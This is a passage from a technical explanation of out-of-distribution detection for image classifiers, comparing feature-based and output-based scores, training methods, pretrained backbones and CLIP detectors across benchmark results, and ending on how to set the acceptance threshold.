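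For real photographs, Ye and colleagues suggest a different cause. Pictures of birds and butterflies often have branches or flowers behind them, and so do many OOD pictures of natural scenes. A network that has learned to rely partly on the background can respond strongly to a scene with no known object in it. Ye and colleagues plotted background features from CIFAR-10 images and features from an OOD dataset on the same two-dimensional map, and the two groups lay close together. Such maps distort distances, so the plot makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

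### Mahalanobis distance

Feature scores avoid the logits and ask how close an image is to the training data. The Mahalanobis score treats each known class as a cloud of points in feature space. To set it up, an engineer runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class $c$ to get its centre, $\mu_c$. The engineer also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread around their centres and how they vary together. The score of a new image is minus the squared distance to the nearest centre:

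$$M_c(x) = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c), \qquad S(x) = -\min_c M_c(x)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance in each direction into units of the usual spread in that direction, so a deviation of a given size counts for more where the training images vary less.

This score is often good at catching far inputs and poor at catching near ones. A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose feature space has 512 directions, and only ten of them help to tell the classes apart. For an ordinary ID image, each direction adds about 1 to the squared distance, so the total averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A near-OOD image, such as the wolf, looks like a dog in almost every respect but lies four standard deviations from the nearest centre in one of the ten useful directions. That adds 16 to its total, which is only half a standard deviation, so the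 AUROC is about 0.64. If the score used only the ten useful directions, the standard deviation for ID images would be about 4.5, and the same 16 would give an AUROC of about 0.94.

A far out-of-distribution image may be four standard deviations from the mean in a hundred directions at once. This adds 1,600 to the sum of squared deviations, which is too much for noise in the other directions to hide.

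Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the weakness to this cause in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more cloud to all the training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S(x) = -\min_c \left( M_c(x) - M_0(x) \right)$$

Here $M_0$ is the squared distance to the centre of this large cloud, measured with the cloud's own covariance. In a direction that doesn't separate the classes, the large cloud and the class clouds have the same centre and spread, so the two distances cancel. In a direction that does separate them, the large cloud is much wider, so $M_0$ stays small and subtracting it removes little of the signal.

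The subtraction can also remove evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. If a broken sensor pushes the features far from their usual values in a hundred directions unrelated to the classes, $M_c$ and $M_0$ both rise by about 1,600 and the difference barely changes.

Both versions assume that the clouds are Gaussian and have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that real features often violate this assumption badly because the length of the feature vector varies greatly between images. The violation is worse in some networks than in others, which helps explain why the score's performance varies so much between models. They divided each feature vector by its length before fitting the clouds, which consistently improved the Mahalanobis scores across 44 ImageNet models with different designs and pretraining.

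### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about how the features are distributed. The method stores the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to unit length, and finds the distance from the new image's scaled feature vector to its $k$-th closest neighbour. The score is the negative of that distance. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the closest one keeps a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.

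The nearest-neighbour score requires storing features from the training images. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at standard precision. Zhang and colleagues timed each method on batches of 200 images. The top softmax probability, the maximum logit and ReAct (described below) added little to the network's running time, while the nearest-neighbour score was among those that could increase it by orders of magnitude. They also point out that stored training features can expose the detector to privacy attacks, which is a concern if the training images are medical scans.

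### ViM and activation shaping

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of information. Training features don't fill the whole of feature space but mostly lie near a smaller subspace, which a standard procedure called principal component analysis can find. ViM takes the part of a new image's features that sticks out of this subspace, the residual $r(x)$, and turns its length into a logit for an imaginary extra class, "none of the above". A constant $\alpha$ scales the residual so that this virtual logit is, on average over the training images, as large as the top real logit. After softmax, the probability of the extra class measures how unfamiliar the image is. Ranking images by that probability is equivalent to using the score

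$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

which is the energy minus the virtual logit. An image with logits (6, 2, 1) and a virtual logit of 4 scores 2.02. With the same logits and a virtual logit of 9, it scores −2.98. ViM can thus reject a far image that has fooled the output scores, provided that its features leave the usual subspace. A near image often stays inside it, and then the residual adds little except noise.

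Activation shaping edits the features before the network computes its logits, then applies an ordinary output score, usually the energy. ReAct caps every feature at a limit taken from the training data. The idea is that OOD images tend to produce a few abnormally large features. Suppose the winning logit is the sum of three features, which are (2, 2, 2) for a familiar image and (0, 0, 6) for an OOD image. Both logits are 6. A cap of 2 leaves the familiar image's logit unchanged and lowers the OOD image's logit to 2.

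ASH sets most of the small features to zero and, in its common form, enlarges the rest. SCALE skips the zeroing and multiplies all features by the same factor, which is larger when activity is spread over many features than when a few dominate. All three methods depend on a pattern in feature sizes, and that pattern differs between networks.

### When far images are the harder ones

Distance from the training data is not all that determines how well a score works. On CIFAR-100, the top softmax probability does slightly worse on far images than on near ones, as the previous section noted, and the results for single datasets are irregular too. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three training runs. The first two columns are near-OOD and the other four are far-OOD.

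| Score | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.773 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.792 | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.559 | 0.615 | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.763 | 0.632 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.982 | 0.538 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.778 | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.834 |
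| Nearest neighbour | 0.770 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| ViM | 0.722 | 0.778 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.759 |

Softmax does worst on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look less like CIFAR-100 than anything else in the table. This may be partly because the network classifies only 77% of familiar images correctly, so many ID images have low scores and a far image doesn't need a very high score to beat them. On CIFAR-10, where the same kind of network is 95% accurate, softmax does better on the far group (0.907) than on the near one (0.880).

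The Mahalanobis ensemble combines distances from several layers of the network instead of using only the last features. It is nearly perfect on MNIST but worse than chance on both near sets, where its AUROC averages 0.463. On Places365, a far dataset like MNIST, it drops to 0.423. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank new classes as more familiar than the training classes. The early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and contrast. These probably make a white digit on a black background easy to detect, but they don't help determine whether a photograph shows a known object.

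This detector's average over the four far sets is 0.660, which is not representative of its score on any of them. Its high score on MNIST shows only that it can detect digits. The relative Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score stay between 0.77 and 0.98 on every set.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also report FPR95, which they define as a miss rate. Their average AUROCs for existing methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so their FPR95 figures for those methods probably come from the same benchmark. If so, those figures are false-alarm rates, because the benchmark defines FPR95 that way, but the AUROCs above are unaffected.

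### The near and far gap on ImageNet

On ImageNet-1K the far group is easier for every score in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, as it should be when the builders sorted the datasets by difficulty. The size of the gap, however, varies a lot from one score to another. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-50:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
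| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH, the best of these, has a higher AUROC than the top softmax probability by 0.105 on far images and 0.022 on near ones. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score are well above softmax on far images but below it on near ones. Ren and colleagues designed the relative Mahalanobis distance to improve near detection, and it raises the near AUROC from barely above chance with the original Mahalanobis distance to 0.770, only 0.010 above softmax.

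Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near images has been slower partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets.

Part of the shortfall comes from the known objects in SSB-hard, which cap the AUROC on that dataset at about 0.79. Even a perfect detector would therefore average only about 0.90 over the near group, and ASH is still well below that.

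More recent results are similar. Denipitiyage and colleagues average the AUROC of 22 post-hoc methods, including two newer than the comparison above, over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet. The best method on near images is GEN, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. It averages 0.844, compared with 0.839 for the top softmax probability. The best on far images is the nearest-neighbour score, which averages 0.895, compared with 0.862 for the top softmax probability.

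In the 200-class version, ViM scores higher than softmax, the oldest score in the field, on the far dataset Textures (0.946 against 0.884) but lower on the near dataset SSB-hard (0.740 against 0.804). Whether ViM improves on softmax therefore depends on whether the system will receive near or far images.

### How rankings change with the network

Results for a ResNet-50 don't carry over to other networks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two kinds of transformer, ReAct and ASH, the two best methods on the ResNet, did much worse, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better than before. The transformers classified about 81% of familiar images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet, but weren't clearly better at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc scores suit the older type of network their inventors developed them for.

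The ranking of methods changes even among ResNets. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ASH has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.753, far below the 0.880 of plain softmax. The Mahalanobis distance is close to useless in the ImageNet-1K table, but it was the best method on NINCO for one of the Vision Transformers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 post-hoc methods on nine networks in a more practical setting. Cameras that monitor seawater take huge numbers of pictures, in which biologists look for a limited set of species, including some that can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants. The benchmark splits 92 categories of pictures from Daya Bay in China into 54 known classes, 26 near-OOD classes of other plankton, and 12 far-OOD classes of bubbles, fragments and particles. A second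 far-OOD group consists of seven general image collections, such as CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN.

The table gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Score | Other plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | General images (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Energy | 24% | 57% | 36% |
| ReAct | 31% | 43% | 66% |
| ASH | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis | 45% | 21% | 0% |
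| Relative Mahalanobis | 32% | 36% | 8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 33% | 28% | 10% |
| ViM | 23% | 14% | 0.01% |

The four scores at the top, all computed from the logits, do worse on at least one far group than on unfamiliar plankton. ASH accepts nearly three quarters of the general images, which have no connection to the sea. The Mahalanobis distance accepts none of them but accepts almost half of the unfamiliar plankton. The relative version does better on unfamiliar plankton but somewhat worse on far images. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, it accepts 35% of the general images, a kind of loss that the subtraction can cause, while the plain version still accepts none.

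ViM is the best or close to it in all three columns. It also has the lowest miss rate on near out-of-distribution images on plankton, but not on ImageNet. The plankton classifier is 95% to 96% accurate with most of the networks, so its familiar images may form tighter clusters than ImageNet's.

An engineer should expect worse figures than these, because Han and colleagues report each score only for the network on which it did best, and they picked that network by its results on the test images. They chose separately for near and far images, so the two energy miss rates in the first two columns come from different networks, and no single system would have both. The far one comes from a Vision Transformer that classifies known plankton with 90% accuracy, and the near one from a DenseNet, another standard design, with 96%.

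Some scores can still be compared on one network. On near images, softmax and energy both did best with the same DenseNet, and their AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.944 and 0.947. When both reject 5% of the known species, energy misses 24% of the unfamiliar plankton, compared with 35% for softmax. When both catch 95% of the unfamiliar plankton, softmax does slightly better, rejecting 19% of the known species to energy's 21%, so the ranking depends on which version of FPR95 is used. Catching 99% of the unfamiliar plankton means rejecting 45% of the known species with softmax and 73% with energy. Some unfamiliar plankton evidently get very high energy scores, and catching them requires raising the threshold past most of the known species.

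Han and colleagues prefer the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because pictures of valuable species are rare and the monitoring programme needs to keep them. The stricter 1% false-alarm rate is relevant for the same reason. At that rate, even ViM misses 64% of the unfamiliar plankton and 46% of the bubbles and particles.

### Whether a classifier can supply the right score

Li and colleagues think better formulas won't solve these problems. They argue that output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the image comes from the training distribution.

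A classifier can be unsure about an in-distribution image, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog. It can also be confident about an out-of-distribution image, as when a cat-and-dog network labels an airplane a dog. Unusual features are also an unreliable sign that an image is out-of-distribution, because a known animal in a rare pose can have them and a new animal can have ordinary features.

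No post-hoc score can remove all of the resulting errors, because it is a function of the features and must give two images with the same features the same score. Suppose the features of 30% of the OOD images are distributed exactly like those of ID images. Whatever the score, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then also accepts 95% of that group, so it misses at least 28.5% of all OOD images. Li and colleagues argue that hybrids of features and logits, such as ViM, don't remove the mismatch, and that larger models, more training data and better estimates of the model's uncertainty don't either.

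The argument shows that such errors can exist, but experiments have to measure how large they are. A network can discard almost everything about an image if it only has to separate cats from dogs, but it has to keep much more to separate a thousand classes. The plankton results show that a classifier can also keep information that its training never rewarded. Those networks were not trained to tell plankton from house numbers, but the Mahalanobis distance and ViM use their features to separate plankton from the general images almost perfectly.

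That success may depend more on crude differences between images than on recognizing what they show. The plankton pictures come from one imaging system, unlike those in the general collections, and *ImageNet-OOD* showed that even a network with random weights can react to blur and noise. Near images mostly lack such clues, so the features have to represent the difference between a known species and its unfamiliar relative. The evidence on near images fits Li and colleagues' argument much better. Across three benchmarks, the best of 22 post-hoc methods improved on the top softmax probability by half a point of AUROC out of 100.

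## Training methods and pretrained models that improve near-OOD detection

When a dog classifier gives a wolf and a husky the same features, a better detection score won't tell them apart. An engineer can instead train the classifier differently or start from a network pretrained on far more images.

Winkens and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes of points $(x_1, x_2)$ that $x_1$ alone can separate. Suppose one class lies near $x_1 = -1$ and the other near $x_1 = 1$, while $x_2$ stays between −1 and 1 in both. A network trained only to name the class can use $x_1$ as its only feature, and the familiar point (1, 0) and the unfamiliar point (1, 8) then have the same feature value. Likewise, a network that tells dog breeds apart by their coats and ears may ignore the body proportions that would distinguish a wolf from a dog.

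Supervised training gives the network no reason to keep $x_2$, though it doesn't force the network to discard it. Winkens and colleagues trained the same classifier on CIFAR-10 five times and ranked each OOD image's score among the ID scores. Between runs, an image's percentile had an average standard deviation of 21 points for CIFAR-100 images and 7 for house numbers. One copy of the network may therefore reject a leopard that another accepts. Winkens and colleagues suspect that networks learn the features needed for near-OOD detection only by chance under supervised training.

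### Contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches a network to tell individual images apart, including images of the same class. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and distorting its colours. The network should give the two copies similar features and all other images different ones. If $u$ and $u^+$ are the outputs for the two copies and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are those for copies of other images, the loss for $u$ is

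$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u, u^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u, u^+)/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(u, u_m)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, the two copies of a dog photograph have similarity 0.9, and the only other images are a second dog at 0.8 and a truck at 0.1. The loss is 0.70. Lowering the second dog's similarity to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.34, so training favors features that distinguish the two dogs. In the two-dimensional example, the network would have to keep $x_2$ to separate points of the same class.

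Winkens and colleagues first train the network for 1,000 passes through the training images using only the contrastive loss. They then train it for another 100 passes for CIFAR-10, or 200 for CIFAR-100, using the contrastive loss plus 100 times the ordinary classification loss. This second stage also uses label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class and keeps each class's features in a tighter cluster. The detector fits a separate Gaussian to each class and uses the highest density as the score.

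The table gives AUROCs. The first three rows use the same network design and detection score, and the last row is an ordinary softmax baseline.

| Training | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near) | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (near and far) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| With contrastive loss or label smoothing | 0.721–0.741 | 0.908–0.909 | 0.988–0.992 |
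| With both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.899 |

On the near pair, the method gains 0.144 over the supervised network with the same score but only 0.012 over the softmax baseline, so much of the improvement makes up for the Gaussian score's poor performance on ordinary features. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the method beats softmax by 0.065, and the benefit is largest for the most easily confused images, those with a CLP between −5 and 0. The average variation between runs on this pair also falls from 21 percentile points to 11.

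The class labels are still necessary. Keshtmand and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with two contrastive networks. One learned without labels and received no later fine-tuning. The other used labels to pull together all images of the same class. All three used a Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance for each class:

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary classifier | Contrastive, no labels | Contrastive, with labels |
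|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 0.656 | 0.398 | 0.625 |

Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that contrastive features learned without labels can compete on far inputs but do poorly on near ones. Nothing in label-free training pushes the network to group a tabby with a Siamese and exclude a leopard. Even on far inputs, the network does worse than chance at detecting handwritten digits when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. Far detection also depends on using class labels in the score. With a score that ignores them, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN falls from 0.908 to 0.574.

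Results on shared test sets are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues ran CSI, a contrastive method from 2020, on a ResNet-18. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.895, slightly above softmax (0.880) and below the nearest-neighbour score (0.906), neither of which requires special training. Classification accuracy fell from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 62% on CIFAR-100. Network size may be part of the reason. Winkens and colleagues say contrastive training creates extra features that need a larger network, and theirs has 6,144 features, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18.

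### Other losses and altered training images

An engineer could also keep the labels as the only training signal and change the loss. Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four losses, five times each. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Prototype loss learns a central point for each class and pulls images towards it. Triplet loss takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and requires the same-class pair to be closer by a set margin. Average precision loss ranks the images of each class above all others. The table gives near and far AUROCs:

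| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | Accuracy on ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.882 / 0.910 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.835 / 0.912 | 87% |
| Prototype | 0.879 / 0.913 | 0.800 / 0.799 | 0.808 / 0.897 | 86% |
| Triplet | 0.889 / 0.923 | 0.770 / 0.805 | 0.744 / 0.847 | 68% |
| Average precision | 0.888 / 0.923 | 0.793 / 0.777 | 0.825 / 0.905 | 87% |

Triplet loss gives the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 by a small margin but the worst on the other two datasets. Cross-entropy is the most consistent. These results fit the two-dimensional example, because all four losses depend only on the class labels and none rewards the network for keeping $x_2$.

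The triplet networks used a nearest-neighbour score and the others used softmax probabilities, so differences between rows may come from the score as well as the loss. Genç and colleagues tested only one network design and did not report FPR95.

Adding a secondary task can make the network learn more features. In rotation prediction, the network must also predict how far an image has been rotated. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.880 with plain softmax to 0.927, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 0.803 to 0.764. On ImageNet-1K the two methods were nearly equal. Winkens and colleagues had warned that an unrelated task may not produce useful features.

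Altering the training images takes little extra computation and has done better on ImageNet-1K. AugMix trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of the same picture. Training with AugMix raised the ASH score's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822, the best near-OOD result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on that dataset, and its far-OOD AUROC from 0.957 to 0.961. They suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns, which OOD images may share.

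Some alterations make OOD detection worse. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so the network learns to split its confidence between classes. In tests by Wang and colleagues on networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mixup cut the energy score's average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 0.945 to 0.835. The average barely changed on tests that hold back some of a dataset's own classes, so testing only on these near-OOD inputs would have missed the drop.

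### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure shows the network some OOD images during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. For a familiar image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The second term is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the loss on an outlier is 2.30 if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each.

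The choice of outliers matters a great deal. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained on 597 ImageNet classes, and for ImageNet-200 on the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. They made sure that no outlier class appeared in the test sets. These are the near and far AUROCs:

| ID data | Top softmax probability | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.948 / 0.960 |
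| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.883 / 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.848 / 0.890 |

The near result on CIFAR-100 is the best of any method they tested, but they attribute it to the similarity between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. Both consist of ImageNet photographs. The average of 0.883 could come from a perfect 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.77 on CIFAR-10, where plain softmax would do slightly better. Winkens and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.757 for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, also below softmax. The network may have learned to recognise ImageNet photographs more than new classes.

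Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence. They tested OOD detection on images from other datasets, and open-set recognition, which is closer to near-OOD detection, on classes held back from the ID dataset or taken from a similar one. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the top softmax probability across six OOD datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. It also improved open-set recognition on three small CIFAR tests, but when both the known and the held-back classes came from Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.787.

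They then moved to larger images and a ResNet-50, with outliers either from Places or from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum logit on the harder half of each test, in which the new classes closely resemble the known ones:

| Known classes | Cross-entropy | Exposure to Places | Exposure to YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
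| Birds | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

Using pictures of scenes as training outliers helps a little on ImageNet but hurts on the three specialised tasks. The much larger web collection hurts on all four. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success on small benchmarks to training outliers that lie close to the test images in feature space. They note that it is hard to find outliers that cover everything a large classifier might encounter. The web photographs may also include birds, cars and aircraft, and training on these as outliers would make the network unsure about its own classes.

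Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 outlier classes. Detection improved on most of their tests with new classes, though not on MNIST, whose digits look little like the outliers. But accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the training, which teaches the network to be unsure about a wide range of inputs, including some it should still be able to classify.

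### Pretrained backbones

A network pretrained on millions of varied images already has features for many things it would not learn from the classifier's own training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan took a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set. Its AUROC was about 0.96, compared with 0.783 for contrastive training on the same pair.

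More recent work often leaves the pretrained network, or backbone, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled images, by training only one linear layer on top of it. On ImageNet-1K, DINOv2 was clearly better at detecting both near and far inputs than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet-1K, and it was also clearly more accurate. CLIP, which classified images by matching them to class names, was much better than the ImageNet-trained network on far inputs but had no clear advantage on near ones.

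*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six pretrained models, including two versions of DINO and three CLIP-type models, without fine-tuning any of them. DINOv2's features worked best by a large margin. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets. The two-dimensional example suggests that this happens because fine-tuning rewards only features that separate the known classes, so the network can lose other features.

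Larger backbones seem to help with near inputs too. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies two scores, one of them the Mahalanobis distance, to frozen features from three sizes of DINOv3. Both scores separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as the model grew. The experiment shrank all images to the lowest resolution among the datasets before enlarging them, so that a detector couldn't separate the datasets by sharpness.

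These results may arise because the model already saw the "unknown" classes during pretraining. ImageNet-21K includes many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the Vision Transformer had probably learned to recognise them before it was tested on them as unfamiliar classes. The overlap is even more direct for SSB-hard, whose classes come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection may have trained on the same images that the benchmark treats as new. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that pretrained models are an exception to their rule of training only on ID images, but they don't measure the effect.

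Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. If a dog classifier is likely to be given images of wolves, a backbone pretrained on thousands of wolf images is a real advantage, and the classifier still has no label for them. But a high AUROC then measures how well the backbone recognises wolves, and is little evidence that it would help detect objects nobody had photographed when the pretraining data were collected, such as a new kind of aircraft. Testing detection of such objects would require classes known to be absent from the pretraining data.

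### Class names and negative labels

CLIP-type detectors can score an image without training on the known classes. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and text similar features. The detector computes the similarity between the image and a phrase for each known class, such as "a photo of a husky", then applies softmax to the similarities. MCM, an early version, uses the highest probability as its score.

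As in an ordinary classifier, softmax can give a known class a high probability even when the image belongs to none of the known classes. Suppose the known classes are "husky" and "beagle", and a wolf photograph has similarities of 0.28 and 0.22 to them. If the detector multiplies these by 100 before softmax, as CLIP normally does, "husky" gets a probability of 99.8%.

A remedy is to add negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Detectors such as EOE get these names from a language model and use the score

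$$S(x) = \max_{i \in \text{known}} p_i - \beta \max_{k \in \text{negative}} p_k$$

with $\beta = 0.25$, for instance. Here softmax runs over both lists. If "wolf" is on the negative list and has a similarity of 0.30, it gets 88%, "husky" drops to 12% and the score is −0.10. A husky photograph with similarities of 0.31 to "husky", 0.28 to "wolf" and 0.22 to "beagle" scores 0.94. The method works well here because someone thought of wolves.

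*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model images as well as text. For near-OOD inputs, its detector picks the most typical image of each known class and prompts a multimodal model for other things that look similar. One example in the prompt pairs a husky with a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda.

The same approach fails on far inputs because the multimodal model, when shown a picture of a known class, suggests labels too close to that class. Xu and colleagues therefore have a language model propose an unrelated class, an image generator draw it, and the multimodal model use the drawing to suggest a more distant label.

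They tested the near version on two small subsets of ImageNet with similar classes, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, using each as the OOD data for the other. The average miss rate at 5% false alarms was 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for EOE and 7.4% for MCM. When they gave the detector the true names of the OOD classes, the miss rate fell to 0.2%, so most of its errors on this test came from not having the right names on its list.

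Pictures help much less on far inputs. With birds, cars, food and pets as ID data, the average miss rate with pictures was 1.4%, compared with 1.65% for EOE and 1.6% for CLIP's maximum logit, which needs no negative labels. On birds, random words from WordNet had a miss rate of 4.3%, almost as low as the 3.9% for the suggested labels.

The two versions also require the engineer to know whether to expect near or far inputs. If the engineer doesn't know, Xu and colleagues suggest mixing labels from both, in equal shares by default.

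### Recent results side by side

The table lists some of the higher AUROCs from 2026 and weaker results from the same papers. The CLIP detector in the second row comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*.

| Detector | ID data | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, near version | ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | Each other (near) | 0.990 |
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 |
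| Genç and colleagues, triplet | CIFAR-10 | OpenOOD near group | 0.889 |
| Genç and colleagues, cross-entropy | ImageNet-200 | OpenOOD near group | 0.835 |
| Xu and colleagues, far version | Birds, cars, food, pets | Plants, scenes, textures (far) | 0.996 |
| Genç and colleagues, average precision | CIFAR-10 | OpenOOD far group | 0.923 |
| Genç and colleagues, cross-entropy | ImageNet-200 | OpenOOD far group | 0.912 |
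| Xu and colleagues, far version | ImageNet-1K | Plants, scenes, textures (far) | 0.838 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the detectors, because changing the ID data can affect the results far more than changing the detector. The far version of Xu and colleagues' detector has both the best and the worst far results. With the same OOD datasets, changing the ID data from a few specialised collections to the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K lowers its AUROC by 0.158 and raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 57%. Switching from EOE to Xu and colleagues' method raises the AUROC by less than 0.003 in either setting.

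The CLIP detectors were also pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, while Genç and colleagues' networks were trained only on the ID images. A near-OOD AUROC of 0.990 on ten or twenty common classes therefore doesn't show that a detector would do equally well on SSB-hard or NINCO.

On ImageNet-200's near group, a ResNet-18 reached 0.835 with cross-entropy in Genç and colleagues' experiments, and the same network design reached 0.848 with outlier exposure in Zhang and colleagues'. Outlier exposure therefore gained about 0.013, using 800 extra classes of ImageNet photographs.

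## Setting the threshold

The usual rule, whatever the score, is to choose a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The engineer runs the classifier on ID images held out from training and sets the threshold at the 5% quantile of their scores, which is the value with 5% of the scores below it. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) gives the same rule for time series such as heart recordings.

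Training images would give the wrong quantile, because the network has adjusted its weights to fit them and they tend to score higher than new images of the same classes. The nearest-neighbour score is an extreme case, because the stored collection contains every training image, so each one is its own closest neighbour. Suppose training images score half a standard deviation higher on average than new ID images. In the bell-curve example from the first section, the 5% quantile moves from −1.645 to −1.145, and the detector rejects 12.6% of new ID images instead of 5%.

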